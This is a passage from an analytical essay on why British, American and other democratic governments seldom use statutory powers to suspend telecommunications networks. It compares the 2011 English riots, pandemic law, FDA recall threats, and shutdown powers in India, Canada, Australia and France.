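Ministers used this power in October 2022, when they directed 35 companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. In April 2025 the government changed how the Act calculates a company's turnover for these fines, evidently because it found some of the law unclear. The fourteenth report under the *Communications Act 2003* says the change removed "any ambiguity".

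Vendor directions have probably not displaced section 132 much. The government worried that Huawei's equipment might let a hostile state spy on British networks or disrupt them in future. Suspending the networks would have caused the disruption that ministers wanted to avoid. Vendor directions may, however, make an emergency that requires section 132 less likely.

Another part of the 2021 Act, which is a closer substitute, lets Ofcom direct a company to take interim action if the company is failing in its security duties and the case is serious enough. If intruders were inside a mobile operator's network, Ofcom might order the operator to isolate the affected systems while most customers kept their service. But the 2021 Act cannot explain why nobody is known to have used section 132 in the 18 years before it.

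### Public health law in 2020

Britain's response to the pandemic is the best-known recent case of ministers choosing between emergency laws. On 26 March 2020, the health secretary made the first national lockdown rules for England under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. He used an urgent procedure that let the rules take effect before Parliament voted. The House of Commons did not approve them until 4 May. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, both Houses would have had to approve them within seven days.

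Ministers gave two main reasons for not using the 2004 Act. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then leader of the House of Commons, told MPs in March 2020 that the government had known about the virus too early for it to count as an emergency under the Act, so using the Act might invite a legal challenge. Ministers also described the Act as a last resort for when there was no time to pass a law or use an existing one, and Parliament had just had time to pass the Coronavirus Act.

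Critics disagreed. Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, argued that ministers had avoided the 2004 Act because it would have subjected them to closer parliamentary scrutiny. The legal scholars Andrew Blick and Clive Walker also thought the government should have used it. The text of the Act supports the critics on Rees-Mogg's point, because it expressly covers human illness and emergencies that are already happening, and does not require an emergency to be unexpected.

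The argument about existing law is stronger. The 2004 Act requires ministers to consider whether other legislation would be enough, and in December 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the 1984 Act authorised the lockdown. Ministers therefore had a respectable legal reason for their choice. They could also have welcomed the lighter scrutiny, so this does not rule out Sumption's explanation.

This episode helps explain why no government has used the 2004 Act, but it doesn't do much to explain why none has used section 132. If ministers prefer whichever law involves Parliament least, section 132 should appeal to them, because it requires no vote.

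### How much substitution explains

Substitution explains small, short restrictions well. At Aldgate and in the New York tunnels, somebody wanted phones off in a limited area and had a quicker way to do it than the national statute. There may have been similar cases, since the London Assembly almost missed one. Substitution also works as an explanation when a single operator is under attack. The operator would usually want the intruders out as much as the government did, and would probably take advice from government security experts without an order. A minister needs section 132 only if an operator refuses, and no operator is known to have refused.

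Informal measures do not explain why the formal powers have not been used for large shutdowns. The Aldgate restriction affected one operator. Even if it reached a kilometre from the station in every direction, it covered about three square kilometres, or 0.2% of Greater London. The longest American case affected two tunnels, and BART's affected four stations. If informal measures were replacing large uses of the formal powers, some city or region should have lost its mobile service at an official's request. A shutdown on that scale would be almost impossible to hide, and there is no known case in Britain or the United States.

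SOP 303, an informal route, was written with whole metropolitan areas in mind and requires much less of officials than a presidential proclamation. Yet it appears to have gone unused at that scale, like section 706. In Britain, the Assembly expected that ACCOLC would not be used that widely either. Officials have had both an easy way and a hard way to shut down a large network and have used neither, so whatever holds them back must apply to the shutdown itself and not only to the statute.

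### The safeguards that informal routes avoid

When officials choose an informal route, the people affected usually lose protections that the statute would have given them. Section 132 includes a test of necessity, a right of appeal and provision for compensation, but none of these applied to the O2 customers around Aldgate. A police officer made the decision, O2 confirmed that the request was genuine, and the callers had no way of knowing why their calls had failed.

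The police still had to respect the Human Rights Act, and BART was still bound by the First Amendment. But someone who thinks the network is busy will not challenge a restriction in court. A restriction may also end before a court can hear the case, and an operator that agreed to it has little reason to complain.

Informality also makes mistakes more likely. The Gold group had considered the needs of all the emergency services and refused to close the network, but a single force then closed it for its own needs. In New York, the agencies could not agree afterwards on who had asked for what. A formal order would at least have identified the person responsible.

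Vendor directions do not have this problem, because Parliament gave them stricter tests than section 132. The safeguards disappear when officials rely on requests or private control of equipment instead of a statute. California's law addresses this by applying to the interruption of service, however officials cause it, so they cannot avoid the court by choosing a less formal method.

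## Political cost and the effects of long disuse

The clearest case of British politicians openly considering a large communications shutdown came in August 2011. Riots had spread from Tottenham, in north London, to other English cities after police shot and killed Mark Duggan. Ministers, MPs and senior police officers discussed cutting off the services rioters were using, but nobody ordered it.

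### The riots of August 2011

On 11 August Parliament returned from its summer recess to hear the prime minister, David Cameron. According to the published text, *PM statement on disorder in England*, he said that "when people are using social media for violence we need to stop them". He said the government was considering, with the police, the intelligence services and industry, whether it would be right to stop people communicating online when it knew they were plotting violence. He had also asked the police whether they needed new powers.

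Cameron did not mention section 132, which may not have covered everything he had in mind. A mobile operator is clearly a provider under the Act. Research in Motion (RIM), the Canadian company behind BlackBerry Messenger, may have been one too, but a website such as Facebook probably wasn't. A minister could still have tried to have mobile data restricted in the worst areas. Three people were dead in Birmingham and shops were on fire, so the threat to public safety was obvious, but showing that a restriction was necessary would have been harder.

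The worst of the rioting was over by the time Cameron spoke, so he was in effect talking about future riots. The Metropolitan Police had increased the number of officers on London's streets from 6,000 to almost 16,000, and he reported good progress in restoring order.

The police had considered a shutdown during the riots. Assistant Commissioner Lynne Owens told MPs the following week that she had "contemplated seeking the authority to switch it off", IBTimes UK reported, but she thought the legality "very questionable" and the police made no request. The messages were also giving the police a lot of information. BBC's *Riots thwarted by Blackberry and Twitter chat* quotes Owens as saying that the police had learned from Twitter and BlackBerry Messenger of plans to attack the Olympic site, Oxford Street and two large shopping centres.

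Some MPs wanted to go further than the police. David Lammy, the Labour MP for Tottenham, called for BlackBerry Messenger to be suspended during the disorder. Louise Mensch, a Conservative, said she would have no problem with Twitter and Facebook taking "an hour off" in a major emergency if the police thought it wise.

The government retreated within two weeks. On the day of Cameron's statement, The Next Web (2011) reported that ministers would meet Facebook, Twitter and RIM. When the home secretary, Theresa May, met them on 25 August, the Home Office said it was not seeking new powers to close networks. In September Tim Godwin, the acting head of the Metropolitan Police, told MPs he was sure the idea was still on the agenda. A Home Office source then said the department would not seek powers to force a suspension, but did not rule out a later ban.

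The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee published its report on 19 December. None of its witnesses recommended shutting down social media in serious disorder. Godwin now said that a shutdown would have been a "net negative", and Lammy told the committee he had changed his mind because the police had restored order without one, according to Out-Law. The committee concluded that flooding the streets with officers was what had worked, according to UK Parliament's *Home Affairs Committee concludes police failed to appreciate magnitude of riot task* (2011).

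An independent panel on the riots agreed in March 2012 that there was "no simple 'switch off' solution". Techdirt's *Independent Panel Compares London Riots To Arab Spring* (2012) quotes the panel's suggestion that the police might instead use mobile networks' systems for detecting crowds.

Most of these reasons are operational. A shutdown would have deprived the police of intelligence, and they had a better option. The 2011 case is therefore weaker evidence of political fear than it first appears, since officials who think an order would backfire have reason not to issue it even if they don't fear the political consequences.

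### Blame and the comparison with Egypt

Ministers still have a political reason to hold back that the break-even rule, which compares an order's cost with the harm it should prevent, leaves out. Suppose a minister suspends an operator with eight million customers for a day, on a warning that has a 20% chance of being right. If the warning is wrong, there is no attack, and if it is right, the order prevents the attack, so the public sees no attack either way. But eight million people know that their phones were dead and who was responsible. If voters blame the minister for the whole cost but give credit for only a tenth of the harm prevented, the expected harm prevented must exceed ten times the order's cost before the minister benefits politically.

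Ministers can also be blamed for doing nothing. A minister who was warned of an attack and did not use the power would face an inquiry if the attack came. This pressure is probably weak for section 132, because few people would know to ask about it. It was strong in March 2020 because the public could see deaths rising, and ministers closed much of the economy despite the immediate and obvious cost. The imbalance should therefore matter most for dangers the public cannot see in advance, such as a cyber attack.

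It fits the riots less well. The damage was on television every night, and several politicians proposed a shutdown without prompting, evidently because they thought a hard line would be popular. The criticism came afterwards, and much of it was about Egypt's shutdown that January.

In a speech in Kuwait that February, Cameron had praised the internet and social media as "a powerful tool in the hands of citizens, not a means of repression". The New Statesman printed that passage beside his August statement. Common Dreams' *British Prime Minister Does a 180 on Internet Censorship* (2011) accused him of being eager "to sacrifice liberty for security". The riots panel later pointed out that Britain had pledged support for the open use of social media during the Arab uprisings.

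The comparison was unfair to what Cameron had said, because Egypt cut off almost everyone to stop a political uprising and he was asking about people who were plotting crimes. But a mobile operator told to stop carrying data in Tottenham can't cut off looters without also cutting off parents trying to find their children, so a suspension would have been much more like Egypt's than his words suggested. No minister is known to have given Egypt as the reason for dropping the idea, and the police evidence would have been a sufficient reason by itself.

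### Whether disuse makes a power improper to use

A longer-term explanation is that a power becomes harder to use the longer it lies idle. Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, made this case in *The Atrophy of Constitutional Powers* (2012). Applied to a suspension power, the argument runs like this:

1. Officials hold the power for a long time without using it.
2. Other people come to expect this, and eventually think that officials are obliged not to use it.
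3. An official who uses it anyway pays a political price, even though the law still allows it.
4. Officials therefore stop treating it as an option.

The British monarch's right to refuse a bill, last used in 1708, is the standard example. A refusal now would cause a constitutional crisis, although no statute forbids it.

The second step is the hardest to establish for section 132. Vermeule (2013), in *Conventions in Court*, distinguishes habits from conventions. The American president's pardon of a turkey every Thanksgiving is a habit, because no sensible person would be outraged if he stopped. A convention is an unwritten rule that people widely acknowledge and regularly follow from a sense of obligation. The obligation may be no more than fear of public criticism, retaliation by the other party or defeat at the next election, or officials may have absorbed the rule so completely that breaking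 it never occurs to them. Vermeule concedes that an outsider can hardly tell these apart.

The disuse of section 132 looks more like the turkey. People can hardly feel bound by a rule about a power they have never heard of. Section 132 may also have had only a handful of plausible occasions for use in 23 years, whereas monarchs could have refused any of the thousands of bills they have approved since 1708. In 2011 critics called Cameron's idea illiberal and hypocritical, but they would have said the same about a power Parliament had passed the week before. Nobody seems to have argued that long disuse ruled out a shutdown.

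The third step is true only some of the time, as Vermeule's own examples show. Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940 despite a two-term convention dating from George Washington. Presidents from Jefferson onwards sent Congress their annual message in writing until Woodrow Wilson delivered it in person, and now they are obliged to appear. Governments have also used emergency laws after decades of disuse. President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act in 2025 after some eighty years, and Canada first used its Emergencies Act in 2022, more than three decades after passing it.

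Constitutional conventions can weaken over time. *Forget Me Not* (2026), a post on the Canadian constitutional law blog Double Aspect, warns that politicians are disregarding or forgetting several Canadian conventions, including the one on who forms a government when no party has a majority. If an expectation against shutting down networks did exist, later ministers might not know about it.

Long disuse weakens a power politically but usually has no legal effect. According to Vermeule, courts in Britain and other Commonwealth countries will recognise a convention but not enforce it. A judge would therefore not quash a section 132 direction merely because it was the first.

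American law is less settled. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Two Edges of Tradition* objects that, when judges rely on tradition, a government can lose a constitutional power by not using it. Disuse is a weaker argument against section 706, which is a statute that expressly allows closures. But in cases under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court has treated an agency's long failure to claim a power as a reason to doubt that an old statute grants it. No president is known to have closed an internet provider under section 706, and a provider's lawyers could cite that as a reason to doubt that the section covers the internet.

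Disuse may do more harm to readiness. Eight years after Parliament passed section 132, one of the country's most senior police officers considered a shutdown during the worst riots in decades and was unsure that it would be legal. She may have been right to doubt it, particularly for Twitter, but if officials had ever practised using the power, she could have had an answer within the hour. Section 132 seems never to have been in working order, so "atrophy" is not quite the right word for its condition.

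### Whether governments act when acting is cheap

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*, start from incentives instead of expectations. A state of emergency gives a government extra powers, but declaring one also has disadvantages, which depend partly on the constitution. For instance, declaring is harder if the legislature must approve it. If governments weigh the extra powers against the disadvantages, they should declare more emergencies where the disadvantages are smaller.

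The two economists studied declarations between 1985 and 2014, when at least 137 countries had at least one state of emergency. They found that, as expected, countries where emergencies were easier to declare declared more of them over natural disasters. Those countries did not declare more of them over political turmoil. Emergencies over turmoil were more likely during an economic crisis. Perhaps governments declare them when they feel threatened, however easy or hard the procedure is, but this is speculation.

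Riots are a form of turmoil, so the study gives no reason to think that an easy procedure would make a shutdown during riots more likely. An epidemic is closer to a natural disaster, and a cyber attack is hard to classify.

The disuse of section 132 is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the theory, because its procedure is about as easy as any could be. The radio power in section 706 raises a similar difficulty. Presidents often declare national emergencies to impose sanctions, and the procedure for closing a radio station is much the same, so the difference in use must come from what happens after the president signs.

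The study also counts emergency declarations, not what governments did under them. A government can declare an emergency after a flood without interfering with any telecommunications network.

In later work, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020) studied how governments responded to terrorist attacks in 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. More attacks made a state of emergency more likely, but governments were less likely to declare one in an election year. The researchers suppose that governments expect emergencies to be unpopular, though there may be other reasons, such as a fear of seeming to interfere with the vote. This is better evidence of political restraint than anything from 2011, because it compares many countries instead of relying on one week in England.

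### Whether the power works as a threat

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) suggests a different view of unused powers. It describes enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts with persuasion, moves up to warnings and fines if a firm resists, and keeps the most drastic sanctions, such as taking away the firm's licence, for the top. Firms respond to persuasion because they know harsher sanctions could follow, so a regulator that hardly ever uses its worst sanction may be doing well.

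For this to work, the sanction must be worse than complying. Section 132 easily meets this condition, because a suspended operator loses its revenue and may also have to compensate its customers.

The firm must also believe that the regulator would go through with a suspension. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that this is a problem for a regulator whose only sanction is drastic, because firms know that it is politically unable to use that sanction except in extraordinary cases. Ofcom is better placed because it can also impose fines and interim security orders. An operator that ignored those might reasonably fear a suspension.

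Finally, the threat works only if the firm can do what the government wants. An operator with intruders in its network can remove them or switch off the affected systems. In a riot the operators have done nothing wrong, and threatening to suspend O2 would not stop the looting. It might persuade O2 to switch off its masts voluntarily, but no British city is known to have lost service that way. The threat argument could explain why no minister has suspended an individual operator, but it does little to explain the absence of large shutdowns.

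### What food recalls show about threats

An empty list of orders can't separate a successful threat from a power nobody dares to use, but other evidence could.

| Evidence | If the power works as a threat | If nobody dares to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that mention the power | Some on record | Few, and vague |
| A firm refuses to cooperate | An order follows | Officials drop the demand |
| Firms' behaviour once the law passes | They comply faster or more often | No change |
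| Preparation | Written procedures, trained staff | Little or none |

Refusals are the most informative, because a bluff looks just like a real threat until somebody calls it.

Much of this evidence exists for a power held by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since January 2011, the FDA has been able to order the recall of any food other than infant formula. It can do so only if there is a reasonable probability that the food is contaminated or contains an undeclared allergen, and that it would cause serious illness or death.

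Congress built the threat of a mandatory recall into the procedure described in the FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority FY 2024*. The agency must first give the firm a chance to stop selling the food and recall it voluntarily. If the firm refuses, the FDA can order it to stop distribution immediately. The firm can then ask for a hearing, which must take place within two days of the order. After that, the FDA can order the recall. Before 2011, the FDA had to rely on voluntary recalls or go to court.

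The FDA's annual reports for the fiscal years 2011 to 2022 and for 2024 record three formal letters and one order.

FDA sent the first letter to Kasel Associates Industries, a pet treat maker, on 13 February 2013, according to the agency's *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority*. FDA gave Kasel two business days to answer. The company "capitulated", in the words of Food Safety Magazine, and recalled every treat it had made in the period in question.

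The second concerned OxyElite Pro, a dietary supplement sold by USPlabs of Dallas. Health officials were investigating an outbreak of hepatitis that had begun in Hawaii. According to the FDA report for 2014, the outbreak affected 97 people, 72 of whom had reported taking an OxyElite Pro product. USPlabs also agreed to a recall.

Triangle Pharmanaturals sold capsules of kratom, a plant with stimulant and opioid-like effects, and several of its products had tested positive for salmonella. The company did not carry out a voluntary recall after receiving a letter from FDA, so in April 2018 the agency issued its first mandatory recall order, covering all the company's foods that contained powdered kratom. FDA's *Fiscal Year 2018 Annual Report to Congress* lists the products.

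These numbers are small compared with the total number of recalls. Companies carried out 431 recalls of FDA-regulated food in 2024 and 523 in 2025, according to Food Safety Magazine. If 2024 was a typical year, there were around 5,500 recalls over the fiscal years that had three letters in total, or one letter for every 1,800 recalls. The Congressional Research Service's *Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Response* calls a producer's failure to recall voluntarily "a rare occurrence".

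The FDA's record with firms that refused to recall products favours the threat explanation. Of the three firms that received letters, two gave way, and the agency followed through against the third. It had also prepared by writing a procedure for mandatory recalls by the end of 2012, seven weeks before the Kasel letter. But three letters are a small sample, and the agency may have sent them only where its evidence was overwhelming.

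The thousands of voluntary recalls are much weaker evidence that the power works. Companies recalled food voluntarily before 2011 too, because they feared lawsuits, bad publicity and the loss of customers. Crediting the threat with any of these recalls would require evidence that firms acted faster or more often once the FDA could compel them. The available evidence is not encouraging. Jarmon (2018), testifying for the health department's inspector general, told Congress that the FDA could not always ensure that firms began recalls promptly. The power thus seems to work once the FDA sends a particular firm a letter, and to have less effect on other firms.

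Section 132 has little in common with this. It does not require Ofcom to first ask the company to act. There is no known letter to an operator that mentions the section, no known refusal, and no published procedure. Officials may have made the threat by telephone, which would leave no public trace. A single letter warning an operator of a suspension, particularly an operator that had already refused a request, would be stronger evidence than another decade without an order.

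The FDA's threat is also believable because carrying it out does little political damage. Ordering a company to withdraw contaminated capsules hurts that company, and officials have test results showing the danger before they sign the order. Suspending a small operator with intruders in its network would be somewhat similar. A national shutdown would cut off phone service to tens of millions of voters over a danger that most of them had never seen.

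## Democracies that have used comparable powers

Indian officials shut down the internet at least 65 times in 2025, under a law whose trigger is no stricter than section 132's. Canada invoked its main emergency law for the first time in 2022, and France blocked a social network in one of its Pacific territories in 2024. Australia has a last-resort power over critical infrastructure that its government finds hard to use. A good explanation of why Britain and the United States leave their powers unused should also fit these countries.

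Only India's power closely resembles section 132. The French government blocked one app while the network kept running, and Canada's 2022 measures dealt with protests and bank accounts, not telephones.

### India's suspension rules

Britain's Parliament created a shutdown power that did not come into regular use. In India, officials ordered shutdowns for years before the government wrote specific rules for them in 2017. SFLC.in, a digital-rights group in New Delhi, has recorded shutdowns since 2012, according to a summary of its *Let The Net Work 2.0* (2025). District magistrates ordered many of the early ones under a general power to prevent disturbances.

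India's *Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services (Public Emergency or Public Safety) Rules, 2017* gave the decision to order a suspension to the home secretary of the central government or of a state, who is a senior civil servant, not a minister. If the home secretary could not act in time, a more junior officer could sign the order, but it lapsed unless the home secretary confirmed it within 24 hours. Each order had to give reasons, and a copy had to reach a review committee by the next working day.

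New rules replaced these on 22 November 2024, but the same officials decide. The 24-hour confirmation requirement also remains, according to SCC Online, a legal news service. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*, officials can order a suspension only if there is a public emergency or a public safety interest, and only if it is "necessary or expedient" for a purpose such as public order. This is a lower bar than the British one, because an official can find a shutdown expedient without thinking it necessary.

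The main change is that the rules now require the government to publish every order with its reasons, area and duration (Agrawal 2024, *Any order suspending telecom services must be public*). An order can last at most 15 days, a limit introduced by a 2020 amendment to the old rules.

The review committee is a weak check. According to Business Standard's *DoT's new Telecom Act rules explained*, the national committee consists of the cabinet secretary and the secretaries for legal affairs and telecommunications, and the draft rules gave it five days to examine an order. Many shutdowns would be over by then. The Internet Freedom Foundation's *A Draft to Disconnect* (2024) objects that the members are officials of similar rank to the one who signed the order, and that they hear from that official but not from the people who lost service.

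The #KeepItOn coalition's yearly reports, as first published, give these totals for India:

| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134 | 121 | 109 | 106 | 84 | 116 | 84 | 65 |

India had 65 internet shutdowns in 2025, according to the latest figure (Aryan, 2026, *India records 65 internet shutdowns in 2025, among top globally*). That was a third of the 195 in the Asia-Pacific region. The Wire reported that Myanmar, under military rule, had 95. India's total was its lowest since 2017, and 2025 was the first full year in which the rules themselves required officials to publish their orders. This requirement may have discouraged some shutdowns, but the total had already fallen by more than a quarter in 2024, before the new rules could have had much effect.

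India's larger population does not explain why it has had more shutdowns than Britain. India has about 21 times as many people, so at India's 2025 rate per person, Britain would have had around three shutdowns that year.

### What the Supreme Court ordered

In August 2019 India's central government ended the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir and cut off phones and the internet there. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the shutdown. In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, decided on 10 January 2020, the Supreme Court held that the constitution protects speech and trade carried on over the internet. It ruled that the government may not suspend the internet indefinitely, that a suspension must be proportionate, and that officials must publish their orders. It also told the review committee to re-examine continuing orders every seven days.

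The court told the authorities to review their own orders but did not restore service in Kashmir. Full-speed mobile internet returned only in February 2021, eighteen months after the cut.

Compliance elsewhere was poor. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that 18 of India's 28 states had shut down the internet at least once between 2020 and 2022, and that 11 of those 18 had not published their orders. A parliamentary committee found in December 2021 that neither the telecommunications department nor the home ministry kept records of the states' shutdowns. The rules did not require orders to be published until almost five years after the judgment.

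India thus has the kind of constitutional ruling that British lawyers expect would restrain a minister, yet officials ordered 106 shutdowns in the year after the ruling and 116 two years after that. Court review seems to restrain governments only if someone can obtain the shutdown order, bring a case before service returns, and persuade the court to do more than tell the government to reconsider.

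### Why Indian officials act and British ministers do not

No British minister has ever used section 132, so the first to do so would face wide press scrutiny. By contrast, an Indian state's home secretary can reuse last month's order and change only the name of the district. India has 28 states and eight territories, so any one of dozens of officials can independently order a shutdown.

The orders are also regional. If a state cut mobile data for a day in a district of two million people, it would affect about one in 700 Indians. The loss would be under $5 million at Deloitte's rate for a highly connected country, which probably overstates Indian costs. The home department would pay none of that loss. This fits the theory that governments use emergency powers more when using them costs little.

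But section 132 also allows a local order that would cause little disruption, and no minister is known to have made one. The difference may lie in who signs the orders and in habit. A civil servant does not face voters, and a district police chief who asks for a shutdown knows from experience that the state will probably agree.

Even within India, a loose trigger and an easy procedure do not produce shutdowns by themselves. The 65 shutdowns of 2025 affected 12 states and territories, according to PWOnlyIAS's *Internet Shutdowns in 2025* (2026), a summary for civil service candidates. The other 24 had the same law and procedure but no recorded shutdown. Ten states had none in the three years that Human Rights Watch studied, though some of them may simply have been calm.

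### Canada's Emergencies Act

Canada's government used its emergency law even though the law set demanding conditions. Parliament passed the Emergencies Act in 1988 to replace the War Measures Act and prevent a repeat of its abuses. No government invoked the new Act for more than 33 years.

In January and February 2022 protesters, many in large trucks, filled central Ottawa for about three weeks to oppose COVID-19 restrictions and the Trudeau government. Others blocked border crossings at Windsor and Coutts. On 14 February the government declared a public order emergency. It banned certain public assemblies and required banks to freeze the assets of designated people. It ended the emergency nine days later.

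To lawfully declare a public order emergency under Canada's Emergencies Act, the cabinet must have reasonable grounds to believe that there is a threat to the security of Canada, as defined in the law on the country's intelligence service. It must also have reasonable grounds to believe that there is a national emergency that exceeds the provinces' capacity or authority and that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. The Act also requires a vote in Parliament and a public inquiry afterwards. The government still used the power, so strict conditions and close scrutiny were not enough to keep it dormant.

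The inquiry and the courts disagreed about whether the government had met the test. The inquiry concluded in early 2023 that the government had met it (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies*). In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that there had been no national emergency justifying the declaration.

The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld Mosley's ruling on 16 January 2026. According to the court's own summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the government had not shown reasonable grounds for thinking that Canada faced a national emergency or a security threat as the Act defines them, or that existing laws were inadequate. The assembly ban also breached freedom of expression, because it criminalised protesters whether or not they were disturbing the peace. The order to the banks breached the right against unreasonable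 searches, because banks had to disclose people's property without a warrant or any set procedure.

The government had argued that judges should defer heavily to the cabinet because it stands "at the apex of the Canadian executive". The court rejected this argument, as the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2026) explains. The rejection was unusual. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) describes "reflexive deference" as the norm when common-law courts review declarations of emergency.

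On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals by two civil-liberties groups. The court's timetable allows written arguments until 10 May 2027, so a hearing before then is unlikely (*Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association*, 2026).

The cabinet used the power after three decades of disuse, and the appeal court's summary does not list disuse among its reasons. The first ruling came 23 months after the government had lifted the measures, too late to affect them. The rulings may do more to restrain the next cabinet, which will know that judges are willing to examine whether an emergency really existed.

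### Canada's new telecommunications power

Since then Canada has acquired a power much closer to section 132. Bill C-8 became law on 15 June 2026 as *An Act respecting cyber security, amending the Telecommunications Act* (Government of Canada, 2026). The industry minister can now prohibit a telecommunications company from serving "any specified person", or order it to suspend service to them for a set period. That person can be another telecommunications company, so the minister could take a small internet provider offline by ordering the large carriers that connect it to stop.

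Canada's conditions for making an order are narrower than Britain's. The order must be necessary to secure the Canadian telecommunications system against a threat, and reasonable given the gravity of that threat. A riot or an epidemic would not qualify unless it endangered the network itself. Disruption of the system does not include the effect of "lawful expression, persuasion or political debate", so a minister could not use the power against protesters for what they post.

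The minister may suspend an individual's service only to counter a specified technical threat. Read literally, this limit does not cover outright prohibitions, which appear in a separate paragraph. A court might well refuse to let a minister exploit that gap.

Parliament barred anyone from claiming compensation from the government for losses an order causes, and it let the minister forbid anyone to reveal that the order exists. But he must then notify a committee of parliamentarians and the intelligence review agency within 90 days. He must also report to Parliament every year on the number and kind of orders he made and why they were necessary.

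No order is known so far, but this means little because the power is less than six months old. The first report covering a full year will not appear for some time, but Canadian researchers, unlike their British counterparts, will eventually have a regular official count that includes secret orders.

### Australia's last resort

The Australian government has said that its own law makes one such power hard to use. Under section 32 of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, the home affairs minister can direct the operator of a critical asset to do something, or to stop doing it, where there is a risk to national security. The minister must first negotiate in good faith and must consider the direction reasonably necessary. The Department of Home Affairs' *Proposed amendments to the Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026) attributes most of the difficulty to two further conditions.

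One condition is that the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) must have issued an adverse security assessment of the company. The assessment must describe the threat and recommend a specific action, although choosing that action often involves economic and commercial questions outside ASIO's expertise. The other condition is that the minister must be satisfied that no existing federal, state or territory regulation could reduce the risk instead. The department complains that this invites arguments about procedure and gives uncooperative companies grounds for long court cases.

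The Department of Home Affairs proposed to require only that the minister obtain and consider advice from ASIO, and consider whether another regulator could deal with the risk more effectively. IAA (2026), an internet industry association, warned that ministers might then use the power as a first resort instead of a last one. The department received 50 written submissions and largely kept its plan. Its *Consultation on proposed amendments to the Ministerial Directions Powers* says the planned bill preserves the power's "last-resort character", because the minister would still have to negotiate first and show that a direction was necessary.

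Public reports do not show whether any minister has used section 32. Parliament of Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2018) has had a section headed "Periodic report" from the start, but no count of directions from those reports has come to light. IAA told the department that ministers have no duty to report on their use of these powers. The department's paper mentions no directions, but it refers to "practical experience" of the provisions, which suggests that officials have at least considered some. Under its proposals, directions would remain unpublished.

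This is the best evidence from any of these countries that legal conditions can keep a power from being used, though it comes from a department that wants a wider power. Slay's *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026) found a more general reluctance to enforce the Act. It criticises a "weak enforcement posture" and calls for regulators to start imposing real penalties, which do not depend on an ASIO assessment. Section 132 has neither of the conditions that Australia wants to relax, and it has no known use either, so Australia's power may still go unused if those conditions are relaxed.

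### France and New Caledonia

On 14 May 2024, the French prime minister ordered a block on TikTok in New Caledonia during riots over a plan to change who could vote there. No specific statute authorised the order. The territory's public telecommunications office helped put the block into effect the next day, according to a decision of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The government declared a state of emergency that same day.

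French emergency law did not cover the blocking of TikTok. A 1955 statute lets the interior minister block communications that incite or condone terrorism during a state of emergency, but heise online's *Without a law* points out that nobody claimed this was the problem with TikTok. The prime minister instead relied on "exceptional circumstances", a doctrine that French judges developed during the First World War to excuse a government that exceeds its normal powers in a crisis.

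Campaigners asked for an urgent suspension of the block and lost on 23 May. The Conseil d'État's *TikTok in New Caledonia* explains that the judge found no evidence of immediate and concrete harm to them and noted that other social networks and the press were still available. La Quadrature du Net, one of the claimants, adds in *TikTok censorship in New Caledonia* (2024) that the court relied on the government's assurance that the block would end soon. The block ended on 29 May, more than 24 hours after the state of emergency did.

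On 1 April 2025 the full court annulled the decision, ten months too late to help anyone in New Caledonia. It accepted that a prime minister may block a social network in exceptional circumstances, but only on three conditions, set out in the Conseil d'État's *In exceptional circumstances, the government may temporarily suspend access*. The block must be essential for dealing with particularly serious events. There must be no technical alternative that would interfere less with people's rights. And the block may last only as long as the government needs to put such an alternative in place.

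The TikTok block failed because it was total and had no end date. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the prime minister had set it to last as long as the disorder did, rather than only until a milder measure could be found.

The government lost the case, but the court approved a power that no statute gives it. Verfassungsblog's *The (TikTok) Ban Is Dead, Long Live the Ban* (2025) warns that the ruling could greatly expand the executive's emergency powers. A future prime minister who sets an end date and looks for alternatives would have a much better chance in court.

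### Which features go with use

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Who must obey | What they can order | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, suspension rules | Public emergency or public safety | Central or state home secretary | Telecoms companies | Suspension in a stated area for up to 15 days | Frequent |
| Canada, Emergencies Act | National emergency that no other law can handle | Cabinet | Anyone the measures cover | Many kinds of temporary measure | Once, in 2022 |
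| Canada, telecoms orders | Threat to the telecoms system | Industry minister | Telecoms companies | Ending service to a named person or company | None, but new |
| Australia, section 32 | Security risk that no other regulation could reduce | Home affairs minister | Operators of critical assets | Doing or not doing a particular thing | Unclear |
| France, exceptional circumstances | Particularly serious events | Prime minister | Whoever can carry out the block | Temporary block of a social network | Once, in 2024 |

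Neither a loose trigger nor clear legal authority distinguishes the powers that governments have used from those they haven't. India has used a power with a loose trigger, but section 132 also has a loose trigger and is unused, and the Canadian cabinet invoked the Act with the strictest trigger in the table. The French prime minister acted with hardly any clear legal authority.

The number of people who can decide fits the pattern of use better. Dozens of officials hold the only power in frequent use, while single ministers or cabinets hold the rest. The scope of the orders also fits. The orders in these cases cut off a district, blocked one app or froze particular accounts, and none closed a whole country's network.

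Visible disorder preceded the Canadian and French decisions and many of the Indian ones. No known order in any of these countries responded to a hidden cyber attack. This supports the suggestion that leaders act more readily against dangers the public can already see. In England in August 2011, however, disorder was visible, the legal trigger was loose and a local order was possible, but the police still decided that a shutdown would do more harm than good.

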